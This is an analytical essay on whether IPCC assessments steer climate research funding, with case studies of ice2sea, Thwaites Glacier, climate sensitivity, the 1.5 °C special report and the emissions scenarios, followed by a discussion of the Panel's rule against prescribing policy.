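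According to the European Commission's *Why the IPCC matters*, the IPCC's reports help it focus EU research on the most pressing gaps, and the EU is also among the top funders of the evidence in those reports. Slides by the French climate scientist Gerhard Krinner (2024) put the EU's share at about 10% of the publications cited in AR6, second only to the US National Science Foundation. The Commission presents this as a success, and it is one, but the uncertainties its officials find in AR6 also partly reflect the Commission's own earlier funding choices.

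Petersen describes IPCC authors who point out a gap in the literature and then do the missing research themselves. Being a lead author also makes it easier to publish, and publishing makes a researcher more influential in the IPCC. He thinks some important questions have gone unstudied as a result. A funder may even want the researchers it supports to work on IPCC reports. The Degrees Initiative, a charity that supports researchers in developing countries who study reflecting sunlight back into space, says 27 people it has funded are or have been IPCC authors or editors. Without that money, the IPCC would probably have had fewer people from those countries who knew the subject.

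The evidence the IPCC cites is also narrow in language and geography. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* found that 99.95% of the 13,500 references in AR6's volume on physical science were in English, and that three-quarters had at least one author based in the United States or Britain.

The IPCC can sometimes draw attention to subjects that have little existing research. Governments can ask about a subject with hardly any literature, as they did with 1.5 °C of warming. Authors can also record a lack of research, as AR5's Asia chapter did with the empty cells in its grid. But a grid only shows gaps in the topics a chapter team thought to include, and people who know about a problem from living with it may have no way to suggest a topic.

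In February 2026 the IPCC held a workshop in Reading, England, on how to assess Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which the Panel has not formally endorsed, lists several aims for the workshop, including recommending to funding agencies how to support the people who hold such knowledge. That support would help them take part in assessments, but it would not by itself pay for research on the questions they raise.

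### What a better study would need

Most evaluations since 2023 have not tested whether research funding follows the gaps the IPCC names. In March 2023 the Commission published an analysis of how much of the research cited in AR6 its programmes had funded, which measures what funders contributed to the report, not how the report affected funding. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, examined whether Working Group III's reports lean towards one kind of modelling, which also concerns what goes into the reports. Sovacool, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *Critically examining research funding patterns for climate change and human health*, searched more than 9 million publicly funded projects to review funding in that field, but did not test whether the IPCC had changed it.

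A proper test would compare funding for each gap on a dated list with funding for a similar question the list left out, beginning several years before the list appeared. The 52 gaps that AR6 authors drew up for the Commission in 2024 would suit this well. They are specific and dated, and the authors did not rank them, so a ranking could not explain why one gap received more money than another. The test would also need the budgets of space and weather agencies, which Dimensions does not cover, and would have to wait until about 2030 for enough grants to count.

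The applications to the Commission's €45 million topic, where applicants chose the gap, already contain some evidence on wording. If the Commission let researchers study them, including the rejected ones, the researchers could see how many teams started from a gap in AR6 and how many found a sentence in AR6 to fit a project they already wanted to do.

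## Did the funded research close the gaps, and how long did it take?

Research gaps can remain open even after they attract funding. Judging what the money achieved means following particular questions from the report that raised them, through the research, to a later report. Two questions are documented well enough to follow this way. One is how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will flow into the sea, and the other is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1990 McBean and McCarthy put the uncertainty at a factor of three for both sea level and temperature.

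### Sea level without an upper bound

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow to the coast, where icebergs break off and the sea melts the rest. By 2007 scientists could simulate snowfall and surface melting far better than flow. They had built their ice-sheet models to study ice ages, with grids so coarse that even the largest glaciers barely showed up. The models could not reproduce the changes that satellites were recording. The problem was also fairly new. Until the early 2000s, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal, scientists put Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise at close to zero.

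In AR4's Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s across six emissions scenarios, excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates of 1993 to 2003. If the flow grew in step with global temperature, the top of each scenario's range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher. The IPCC said that larger values were possible, but that understanding was "too limited" to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

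This was an unusually useful statement of a gap. It identified both the missing process and the reason for omitting it, which was that the published literature offered no basis for including it. The gap also mattered to people who build sea walls, because they have to plan for the bad case and AR4 had no figure for it.

### ice2sea

The European Commission addressed the question in its 2008 environment call. David Vaughan, a glaciologist at the British Antarctic Survey, coordinated the winning project, ice2sea. According to the call text, which Vaughan quotes in slides from 2009, the project was expected to quantify the risk that melting ice would greatly accelerate sea-level rise and to "contribute to the Fifth IPCC Assessment". The project objective listed on CORDIS cites the latest IPCC report on the uncertainty about continental ice.

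*Dettagli progetto ICE2SEA*, a record kept by ENEA, an Italian partner in the project, lists an eligible cost of €13,632,213, an EU contribution of €9,994,842, and project dates of 1 March 2009 to 31 May 2013. The European Commission (2010) lists the same grant in its catalogue of marine projects.

Researchers at 24 institutes did fieldwork, analysed satellite data and built new models. The best of these models used a fine grid near the coast, where ice moves fastest, and a coarser one inland. They also tracked the grounding line, where a glacier leaves its bed and begins to float, which older models had done poorly. The project ran its projections to 2200 because the bodies planning Dutch and English sea defences had found AR4's hundred-year horizon too short.

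In its final report, ice2sea projected that land ice would add 3.5 to 36.8 centimetres to sea level by 2100 in a mid-range emissions scenario:

| Source of ice | Lowest projection (cm) | Highest projection (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Greenland | 0.5 | 18.3 |
| Glaciers and ice caps elsewhere | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **36.8** |

The project also settled some narrower questions. Many glaciologists had worried that meltwater would reach the bed of the Greenland ice sheet and make the ice slide much faster. In the new models, this effect moved ice around within the sheet but added little to sea level by 2100.

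The Antarctic figure was the least reliable. Outside the Antarctic Peninsula, the team modelled the flow of only about 40% of the ice sheet, and included little of the ice's effect on the ocean and atmosphere. As a check, researchers at the University of Bristol asked 13 experts for estimates and combined them statistically. The combined estimate gave a 1-in-20 chance that the two ice sheets would add more than 84 centimetres to sea level by 2100. The highest modelled figure for the two ice sheets was about 24 centimetres.

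### What AR5 could use

AR5 included rapid ice flow in its sea level projections. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (2013) attributes AR5's higher figures than AR4's partly to this and partly to better modelling of melting ice and of water expanding as it warms. For the highest emissions scenario, the top of AR5's likely range was 0.98 metres by 2100. The scenarios had changed since AR4, so the two reports' figures are not strictly comparable.

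It is harder to establish how much of this was due to ice2sea. According to the project's final report, its publications contributed to Working Group I's projections, but the report elsewhere describes Working Group II as the main user, so the project's account of its own influence is a little imprecise. The report also credits several independent groups and SeaRISE, an American-led programme that was looking for the upper limit of the ice sheets' contribution. Working Group I accepted papers up to 15 March 2013, and ice2sea launched its overall synthesis in May, so AR5 could draw on individual ice2sea papers but hardly on the combined result.

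Scientists still had no upper bound for sea-level rise. The IPCC concluded in AR5 that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor could push the rise well above the likely range this century. It could not quantify the extra rise precisely, but had medium confidence that it would not exceed several tenths of a metre. Two years later, Clark and his co-authors (2015) still thought it impossible to make reliable estimates outside the likely range. They had low confidence in estimates based on expert elicitation, the method the Bristol researchers had used to produce ice2sea's only figure for the bad case.

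### Thwaites Glacier

The next large programme studied Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, where a collapse might begin. The glacier drains an area about the size of Britain and already accounts for around 4% of global sea-level rise. Its bed slopes downward inland. Warm, deep seawater can flow down that slope under the floating ice and melt it from below, so the grounding line retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster.

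The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Britain's Natural Environment Research Council published a joint call on 20 October 2016, with proposals due on 1 March 2017, as NSF's *Thwaites* (2016) shows. NSF (2016) announced up to $25 million for research, with logistics on top. On 30 April 2018 the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration launched eight projects worth £20 million, or about $25 million, and estimated that logistics could cost as much again. The nearest permanently occupied station is more than 1,600 kilometres away. (The UKRI's *Future of Thwaites Glacier and its contribution to sea level rise* page gives the budget as $20 million, probably a slip for pounds.)

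It is less clear that the IPCC influenced this call. In slides from the day of its release, NSF traces it to a 2014 survey of Antarctic research priorities, a 2015 National Academies report and workshops in both countries. The slides also feature a 2016 modelling study by Robert DeConto and David Pollard, who found that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if tall ice cliffs collapsed under their own weight. A planning document from the WAIS Workshop (2016), a meeting of West Antarctic specialists, attributes the choice of Thwaites to the large changes already under way there and its potential effect on sea level. Glaciologists could see from satellite images, without an assessment, that the glacier was speeding up.

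Vaughan coordinated ice2sea, then co-led AR5's chapter on observed changes in ice, and later became the lead British scientist for Thwaites. The lasting product of ice2sea may have been the people it trained and the models it left behind, as its final report predicted. The report estimated that any set of sea-level projections would stay useful for about five years.

The Thwaites programme planned its main field seasons for 2019–20 and 2020–21, and Working Group I stopped accepting papers for AR6 in January 2021, so most results came too late for the report. AR6 gave a likely sea level rise of up to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, a range that excluded the least understood ice processes. It could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Fourteen years after AR4, the IPCC still had no upper bound, but coastal planners now had a low-confidence figure for the bad case.

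In 2024 collaboration members led by Mathieu Morlighem reported that Thwaites was unlikely to collapse through cliff failure this century, which weakens the most alarming projection. When the collaboration summed up its work that September, its scientists still expected the glacier to retreat further and faster. They also warned that the large models did not yet include some newly discovered processes that could cause rapid loss.

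### Why clouds make sensitivity hard to estimate

Ice flow became an urgent question only in the 2000s, whereas the question of climate sensitivity is older than the IPCC. The IPCC defines sensitivity as the average surface warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles. It describes how strongly the climate responds and does not forecast the temperature in any particular year.

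Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet radiates about 3.2 more watts per square metre to space for each degree Celsius it warms. If nothing else changed, it would come back into balance after warming by 4 ÷ 3.2, or roughly 1.2 °C.

Warming also adds water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, to the air, and melts snow and ice, exposing darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Together these effects cancel about 1.45 of the 3.2 watts, leaving 1.75, which would mean 2.3 °C of warming. Clouds are the last large term. Low clouds mainly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones mainly warm it by trapping heat, so the result depends on which kinds of cloud change and where.

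If clouds cancel another 0.45 watts, the remaining 1.3 gives about 3.1 °C. If they cancel 0.9, the estimate rises to 4.7 °C. Because the calculation divides by the remaining watts, the same error in the cloud term changes the estimate more when the estimate is already high. This is why scientists found high values so hard to exclude.

Clouds are also hard to model because the air currents that form them can be a few hundred metres across, while the grid boxes of a global climate model are often around 100 kilometres wide. Modellers therefore have to represent clouds with approximate rules, and different rules give different estimates of climate sensitivity.

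### Forty years at 1.5 to 4.5

The familiar range for climate sensitivity comes from a 1979 committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The IPCC's ranges stayed close to it for more than three decades.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | None |
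| AR4, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 |
| AR5, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | None |
| AR6, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

Some progress doesn't show in the numbers. Charney's committee had only a handful of models. AR4 was the first to derive a likely range by combining models with constraints from observations, and it judged values below 1.5 °C very unlikely. It still reported clouds as the largest source of uncertainty.

AR5 then widened the range again by lowering the bottom to 1.5 °C. Some earlier studies had calculated sensitivity from the warming observed so far and got low values. AR5 gave no best estimate because the different kinds of evidence disagreed. Someone judging the research only by the width of the range would have concluded in 2013 that 34 years of work had achieved nothing.

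### What narrowed the range

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Processes.** Satellite observations and very detailed simulations of small patches of sky indicated how each type of cloud responds to warming. The total effect was probably to amplify it.
- **Recorded warming.** Thermometer records since the nineteenth century make very low values implausible. They say less about high values, partly because particles from pollution have masked some of the warming, and partly because the oceans have so far warmed in a pattern that may have produced unusually many reflective clouds.
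- **Past climates.** During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, carbon dioxide was much lower and ice covered far more land. The planet would have cooled more than it did if sensitivity were above about 4.5 °C.

Sherwood and his colleagues estimated how probable each body of evidence would be at every possible value of climate sensitivity, then multiplied these probabilities together. The method works only if the errors in each line of evidence are largely independent of those in the others. If three independent methods each gave 3 °C with an error of 1.5 °C, their combined error would be about 0.9 °C, even though no single method had improved. But if all three relied on the same faulty cloud model, they would share its error, and combining them would not reduce it.

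"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (2020) gave a two-thirds probability, in its central calculation, that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. Under other assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. AR6 separately assessed similar lines of evidence and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, half as wide as AR5's.

The estimated range of climate sensitivity narrowed because scientists stopped treating the spread of the models as the measure of uncertainty in the estimate. More model runs alone would not have narrowed it. The newest generation of climate models, prepared for AR6, gave sensitivities from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, a wider spread than the previous generation.

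### Targeted programmes or general progress?

Sherwood's assessment grew out of a March 2015 workshop in Germany, held under the WCRP's Grand Challenge on clouds, circulation and climate sensitivity. The WCRP gave specialists in clouds, temperature records and ancient climates a defined question and a reason to spend five years reconciling their estimates. That coordination deserves much of the credit, and it cost very little compared with the satellites.

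But the group could combine only what others had already produced, often for other reasons. McBean and McCarthy note that the WCRP had been collecting global cloud statistics since 1983, before the IPCC existed. NASA launched Terra, the first large satellite of its Earth Observing System, in December 1999. Researchers reconstructed ice-age temperatures for many purposes besides estimating climate sensitivity. Three more decades of warming also provided evidence that funding could not have produced earlier.

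So a targeted programme deserves most of the credit for the final step, and general progress deserves it for nearly everything that step depended on. The balance is different for ice. AR4 identified a missing process, the European Commission funded models of it, and such models were available for AR5, one assessment cycle later. Other groups were working on the same problem, and some of this would have happened without the EU's €10 million, though probably more slowly and with less coordination.

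Sommeria reports that respondents to the survey before the 2014 Bern workshop named ice-sheet dynamics and cloud feedback as the main areas of progress since AR4. These were also the subjects on which the IPCC's stated ranges looked least settled. Scientists can learn a great deal about a process before they can narrow a range, so a funder who looks only at the range will miss that progress.

### The measured delays

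The table counts years from the assessment that named each gap. The starting points are partly a matter of choice, particularly for Thwaites, whose funders did not cite the IPCC.

| Gap | Named | Money | Main result | Next assessment able to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice flow, through ice2sea | AR4, February 2007 | March 2009 (2 years) | May 2013 (6 years) | AR5, September 2013 (6½ years) |
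| Antarctic collapse, through Thwaites | AR5, September 2013 | April 2018 (4½ years) | September 2024 (11 years) | AR7, in preparation |
| Climate sensitivity | IPCC, 1990 | US budget for fiscal 1992 (1 year) | July 2020 (30 years) | AR6, August 2021 (31 years) |

Climate sensitivity research was funded fastest but took longest to produce an answer. The early start meant little, because American agencies already had cloud research they could expand. For ice2sea, the European Commission wrote the deadline for the next IPCC assessment into its call for proposals. The project just about met that deadline, with a partial answer. McBean and McCarthy had forecast that answers would take from several years to more than a decade, which was right for ice2sea but far too optimistic for clouds.

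Other uncertainties persisted too. In their keynote talk in Bern, Thomas Stocker and Gian-Kasper Plattner of Working Group I reviewed uncertainties that had lasted through five assessments and 25 years, including those about the water cycle, the carbon cycle, sea level and climate feedbacks. They asked whether the WCRP's Grand Challenges were ready to reduce them. Sandrine Bony and her co-speakers argued that most of the key uncertainties came down to two questions, how sensitive the climate is and how atmospheric circulation responds to warming. If they were right, the IPCC's practice of listing the uncertainties separately makes the research problem look more scattered than it is.

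### Did anyone need the answer?

Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 while the estimate was still 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Another speaker in Bern, the climate scientist Reto Knutti, thought that a more accurate figure for how much carbon dioxide the world can emit and still stay under 2 °C was unlikely to make it easier for countries to agree on how to share the burden of cutting emissions.

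Bony and her colleagues argued instead that better bounds on sensitivity could guide more effective mitigation. In 2015, the economist Chris Hope estimated the value of knowing more about a closely related quantity, how much the planet warms while carbon dioxide is still rising. In his model, halving the uncertainty about it was worth about $10 trillion if it happened in time to adjust emissions from 2020. But his estimate depends on governments then choosing the best path for emissions, which Knutti doubted they would do.

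Knutti's argument is the stronger one for emissions targets. Even the old range was enough to justify large cuts, and the main practical effect of AR6's narrower range is to remove the hope that warming might be mild. The argument is much weaker for coasts, where engineers have to choose how high to build a sea wall. The ice2sea team estimated that some European sea defences would cost more than €20 billion each, so building too low or needlessly high is an expensive mistake. Planners can reduce the risk by building in stages and leaving room for additions, but they still need to know how soon the next stage might be due. London first considered a barrier across the Thames after the 1953 flood and opened it in 1983. With lead times that long, research that takes decades can still produce an answer before construction begins.

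## Can a report that must not prescribe policy still steer research?

AR4 acknowledged that it could not give an upper bound for sea-level rise, but it made no recommendation. Officials in Brussels made the decision to fund ice2sea.

A defender of the IPCC's neutrality would say this is how the system is meant to work, because naming a gap is a finding about the literature like any other. Whether scientists can put an upper bound on sea-level rise is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on whether someone wants sea walls. A minister can accept that answer and still decide to fund hospitals instead.

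Saying that "more research is needed on X" implies that the answer is worth its cost. Because taxpayers fund most climate research, this is advice about public money. McBean and McCarthy gave that advice openly in 1990, when they appealed to funding agencies for commitments. Leaving such statements out only partly avoids giving advice, because nobody could list everything that scientists have not studied, so authors mention the gaps they think matter. In *Climate Science for Policy?*, her doctoral thesis on the IPCC, Livingston (2018) concluded that authors' selections of findings for policymakers "are not neutral choices", and the same must be true of their selections of gaps.

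An author can also state a research need conditionally, which is probably the most useful form for a funder. For example, if you want to know how high to build a sea wall, you need to know how fast the ice will flow. The author can defend this sentence on the evidence because the reader supplies the aim, but still has to decide which readers' aims to write for.

### Map-makers and advisers

*A Critical Assessment of the IPCC*, the Cambridge volume edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), contains most of the positions in this dispute. Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, thinks that nobody can permanently settle the line between relevance and prescription, because governments draw it in different places. His main example is the "burning embers" diagram, in which Working Group II used blurred bands of colour to show how serious different impacts become as the world warms. The group meant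 it to help governments decide what counts as "dangerous" climate change, which the UN climate convention commits them to prevent.

A reviewer for the US government thought even implying there was enough evidence to make that judgement came close to prescribing policy. When the authors revised the chapter for AR4, an American reviewer found it almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with the 2 °C target. At the approval session for AR5, the British delegation, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the dotted lines from the figure so that it would "appear scientifically neutral".

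In their chapter, Lidskog and Sundqvist go furthest in challenging the rule against prescribing policy. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own emissions target, so governments now need to know which measures work in their own conditions more than they need proof that the climate is changing. Lidskog and Sundqvist conclude that to stay relevant the IPCC "needs to provide policy advice". But they want its authors only to present several options and judge how feasible each one is, without advocating any, and they don't regard this as prescription in the narrow sense. They also want much more social science in the assessments, which would matter to funders because social scientists would identify different research gaps.

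The best-known defence of the boundary comes from Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of Working Group III, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. As Mahony summarises it, they see IPCC authors as map-makers. Governments choose the destination, such as 2 °C, and the authors chart the routes to it with their costs and side effects. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that such a map reflects values, and they want authors to accommodate a range of them. In practice this is very close to what Lidskog and Sundqvist call advice, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the IPCC's role than about what it should do.

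According to *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018), one reason the IPCC stopped recommending policy in 1990 was that developing countries feared a close link between science and negotiation would leave them with less influence, since they had fewer scientists. This older defence of not prescribing policy seems to me the better one, because the evidence in IPCC reports still leans towards a few rich countries. A panel that told everyone what to study would largely pass on those countries' priorities.

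An error in AR4 quickly damaged India's trust in the IPCC. The report falsely claimed that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, which the Indian government had challenged during the review. After the claim spread through the world's press, India commissioned its own glaciologists and set up a national network for climate assessment.

Governments like the rule that the IPCC must not prescribe policy, and they fund climate research themselves. When the IPCC agreed in April 2016 to write the report on 1.5 °C, the German Environment Ministry's press release *Implementation of Paris Agreement* (2016) described the Panel as a body that informs decisions without recommending action. It also listed the climate research that Germany was funding to obtain "the necessary scientific knowledge".

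### Two years to produce a literature

The Special Report on 1.5 °C is the clearest case of an IPCC report that prompted new research. Governments requested it when little had been published on the subject. In April 2016, four months after the request, Future Earth announced a workshop with the IPCC for that August. Researchers had roughly two years to get funding, do the work and publish it in journals.

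Three countries show how funders responded:

| Funder | What it paid for | Link to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Research Council of Norway | Five projects, from a call that four of its programmes issued in spring 2016 | Norwegian researchers could contribute to the report |
| Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) and its business and energy ministry | Ten projects worth £963,959, from a call in July 2016 | Papers ready to submit by October 2017 |
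| German research ministry | HAPPI-DE, a set of climate simulations, from a call in 2016 | Simulations finished by autumn 2017 |

The British call required each project to feed directly into the IPCC's report or provide evidence for Britain's own carbon budgets, and preferably to do both (Pidcock, 2016, *UK unveils research priorities for 1.5C climate change goal*). No grant could exceed £100,000 or last longer than 12 months. The funded projects studied, among other things, how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit, how much methane thawing permafrost would release, and whether there is a temperature beyond which the Greenland ice sheet is bound to collapse.

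Applicants responded by planning work to inform the special report. In the UKRI grant record for *Quantifying the cumulative carbon emissions consistent with a 1.5C global warming (TCRE1.5)*, the researchers name the report as the main beneficiary of their work. They chose journals that post papers for open discussion before accepting them, so that IPCC authors could cite the work early, and promised to send every paper to the report's co-chairs and relevant lead authors.

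The largest joint effort was HAPPI, a collaboration of 44 institutions that modelled how extreme weather would differ between 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming. *Half a degree additional warming, prognosis and projected impacts (HAPPI)* (Mitchell, AchutaRao et al., 2017) explains why existing simulations could not be used to isolate this difference. Those simulations started from an emissions scenario, and even under the lowest scenario, temperatures varied so much between models that they covered both 1.5 °C and 2 °C, which would have hidden the effect of half a degree.

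HAPPI's designers turned the procedure round and started from the temperature:

1. Each modelling centre simulated the recent decade, 2006 to 2015, using the sea temperatures that people had actually measured.
2. It simulated the same decade again in a world 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, by adding the expected warming to those sea temperatures.
3. It did this once more for 2 °C.
4. It repeated each decade 50 to 100 times with slightly different starting weather, which gave 500 to 1,000 years of data per world, enough to count rare heatwaves and floods.

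The centres used models of the atmosphere without a full ocean, which made so many repetitions feasible. Mitchell and colleagues thank public funders in Britain, Norway, the United States, Japan and Germany in their acknowledgements. Their data policy also followed the IPCC's calendar, requiring anyone who used the data before the report's cut-off date to offer the core team co-authorship.

The papers arrived in time, and the special report cites them, according to the German climate computing centre, DKRZ. *Effekter av 1,5 grader global oppvarming* (2018), the Research Council of Norway's account of its five projects, reports that winter rain around the Mediterranean decreases considerably more at 2 °C than at 1.5 °C, and that one study found 20% more heat-related deaths. The special report cites more than 6,000 studies in all, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *IPCC publish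 report on global warming of 1.5°C*, though most of these can't have been about 1.5 °C specifically.

So funders can fill a gap within an assessment cycle, and cheaply, if the work needs mainly computers and people who already know how to do it. A new ice core could not have been drilled by October 2017. But HappiEVA's *The project* describes Norway's contribution to HAPPI as an ad hoc addition to a project that the Research Council was already funding, and several of the British winners were refining estimates from models they already had.

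The IPCC did not ask ministries for money for its report on 1.5°C of warming. It accepted a question from governments, agreed an outline and announced a cut-off date, and funders timed research to meet that date. *Taking science by surprise*, by Livingston and Rummukainen, uses the report as a case of the IPCC organising research, a role that earlier scholars had mostly overlooked. But governments began the steering by asking the question, and they also influenced the process at several later points. The British government paid for some of the evidence, and the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology then helped to brief British officials on the results while governments were reviewing the report's final draft. The Tyndall Centre's *The implications of global warming of 1.5°C and 2°C* mentions that Rachel Warren of the University of East Anglia led one of the NERC projects and was also an author of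 the report. None of this is improper, and other governments and reviewers could object to any sentence in the report. But the Panel's neutrality covers only its own part of a process in which governments also ask the question, fund research and review the draft.

Some governments thought the result was not neutral. At the UN climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

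### A tender with an aim

The IPCC also doesn't control what funders do with the research gaps it identifies. In July 2018 the British ministry offered a contract worth about £250,000 to study the impacts of warming between 1.5 °C and 4 °C. The tender, UK SBS's *Climate impacts between 1.5°C and 4°C of global warming*, addresses a gap from AR5. Most of the studies in that report looked at either 2 °C or 4 °C, while countries' pledges at the time pointed to between 2.7 °C and 3.7 °C, so policymakers had the least evidence about the most likely levels of warming.

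This is a sound reason for a study, but the ministry's stated aim was to support Britain's policy of persuading other countries to cut emissions more. It expected the research to identify "the benefits and avoided impacts of stronger action". It also wanted the papers published in time for AR6, and listed Brazil, China and India among the countries to study.

The IPCC had described the gap neutrally, but it became the basis for a project with a diplomatic purpose, whose results would return to the IPCC as ordinary peer-reviewed literature. The researchers could still have found that stronger action brought little benefit, and peer review gives some protection against slanted analysis. But it doesn't correct a slanted choice of questions. If one government pays for studies of the damage that climate policy avoids, and nobody pays for equally careful studies of the policy's costs, even an honest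 assessment will lean in the policy's favor.

### Handing over the scenarios

The IPCC has tried to avoid this kind of involvement by moving work out of the Panel, most clearly with emissions scenarios, the descriptions of possible futures on which all projections depend. For the assessments up to 2007, it relied on its own set, published in 2000, which consisted of stories about population, trade and technology and assumed no climate policy. In April 2006 the Panel decided to stop producing scenarios itself and leave the job to researchers, so that it would only assess knowledge. In Beck and Mahony's slightly different account, the IPCC was to commission scenarios from those researchers "along certain lines".

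These researchers build integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy, land use and the climate in one calculation and typically look for the cheapest way to reach a given target, so starting with a target suited their methods. The new scenarios, called Representative Concentration Pathways, started from how much extra heat the atmosphere would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers then worked out what kind of society could lead to that level.

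An expert meeting in September 2007 had to choose between 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre for the lowest pathway. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, so it was hard to call representative of the literature, and the group itself regarded it as exploratory. But Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would itself be "policy prescriptive", because it would remove that future, and the policies leading to it, from consideration.

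Both sides appealed to neutrality, but one thought it meant reflecting what researchers had published and the other thought it meant keeping every option open. The IPCC had asked for scenarios covering the full range of the literature, so 2.6 remained under consideration. A special committee then checked whether the pathway's logic and arithmetic were sound and whether other groups could reproduce it. An EU-funded project invited the two main European teams to produce 2.6 pathways "with which they were comfortable", and two more groups also tried. All succeeded, and 2.6 became one of the official pathways.

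The 2006 decision kept the IPCC from writing scenarios, but policy still influenced the scenarios that others wrote. The EU was interested in a low pathway and paid for some of the replication. Moving the work outside the IPCC also meant that the Panel's safeguards no longer applied, such as rules on the balance of authors and published answers to every reviewer, although outside committees did their own checking.

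### Carbon removal as an accepted option

All the models that reached 2.6 watts relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow, a power station burns them, and engineers capture the gas and bury it. In theory, this produces energy while removing carbon from the air. Modellers used it partly because, once the price of emitting carbon in a model is high enough, removing carbon becomes cheaper than cutting the last emissions, so the model's solution includes removal on an enormous scale. Nobody had tested BECCS at anything like that scale, and the committee had asked only whether the calculation was consistent, without considering whether the world could do it.

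AR5 drew on these pathways in 2014. Critics such as Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused the modellers of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear, namely that their targets were still within reach even though emissions had kept rising. Beck and Mahony argue that pathways from an authoritative body have a "world-making" power, because they turn a speculative technology into something governments can plan around. Mahony points out that since 2015 BECCS has increasingly appeared in national policy scenarios, including those of Britain's grid operator in 2021.

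Research funding followed too. Two of the five Norwegian projects on 1.5 °C were about BECCS, and the stated reason for one was that the IPCC's latest report had shown the target to be practically impossible without such technologies. In Britain, one of the ten NERC projects studied whether the harm to food and water from using land for BECCS would outweigh the climate benefit.

The IPCC was not the only cause. One of the four programmes behind the Norwegian call, CLIMIT, exists to fund research on carbon capture and storage, so Norway would have been interested anyway. AR5 helped steer both Norwegian projects towards BECCS but did not determine their conclusions, which were quite different. Helene Muri simulated using 4 to 5% of the world's ice-free land for BECCS by 2100 and found that the world would still miss the 1.5 °C target. In her simulations, clearing tropical forest for the crops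 made the planet warmer. According to Norges forskningsråd, Asbjørn Torvanger, who studied how governments could regulate BECCS, recommended extensive public support to get it started.

### The modellers' reply

Modellers answer that pathways are conditional. They show what would have to happen for the world to reach a target, without "judgment as to their desirability", in the words of the experts who planned the new pathways. The assumptions were also openly stated. The committee that examined the 2.6 pathways wrote that their technological and institutional requirements would be very challenging to meet. Governments needed to know how much the 2 °C target already depended on removing carbon, and leaving BECCS out would have hidden this.

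I find this convincing as a defence of including the low pathway, but less so as a defence of the whole set. A map-maker should show several routes, but every route to 2.6 relied on BECCS, which was untested. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen have described the result as a corridor. Models designed to find the cheapest path through a growing economy were unlikely to produce alternatives such as much lower energy demand or an end to economic growth. Modellers have since begun to explore such futures, and one of the four illustrative pathways in the 2018 special report avoids BECCS by assuming that the world needs far less energy.

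### Counting the models' influence

Gusheva and colleagues analysed all 33,585 references in Working Group III's six reports. On average, 10.2% came from integrated assessment modelling, a field that produces at most 1% of the literature on climate change. Working Group III covers only mitigation, so the mitigation literature is a fairer comparison, but even there the field's share of references was three to eight times its share of the literature.

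The summaries that governments approve drew even more heavily on this research. From the third assessment to the sixth, chapters that took more than a fifth of their references from it made up 14.4% of the reports but received 28.8% of the citations in the summaries. The summaries cite whole chapters, though, so some of these citations must rest on other work in the same chapter. The researchers also counted by author, so a modeller's paper on another subject could count as modelling.

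On average, about a dozen researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the integrated assessment research cited in each IPCC report. Most were men, and most of the field worked in the United States, Germany or the Netherlands. Since the second assessment, most of these dominant researchers had also helped write the report that cited them.

Gusheva and colleagues suggest several explanations besides favouritism. No other field had gathered its results in a form so convenient for policymakers. Delegates may also find it easier to agree on global results, which commit no particular country to anything. Modelling's influence has also declined. It supplied more than a tenth of the references in over 60% of AR5's chapters, but in only 20% of AR6's.

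They also expect a favoured field to attract more funding at the expense of others, but they did not measure funding. The sequence is a plausible hypothesis, since an ambitious young economist in 2014 could see what kind of work Working Group III cited.

### What the rule stops

IPCC authors must not prescribe policy, so they cannot tell a government to fund something or to choose one pathway over another. They still named research priorities under that rule as late as 2001, so the unranked lists of uncertainties since then are a habit that the Panel could change.

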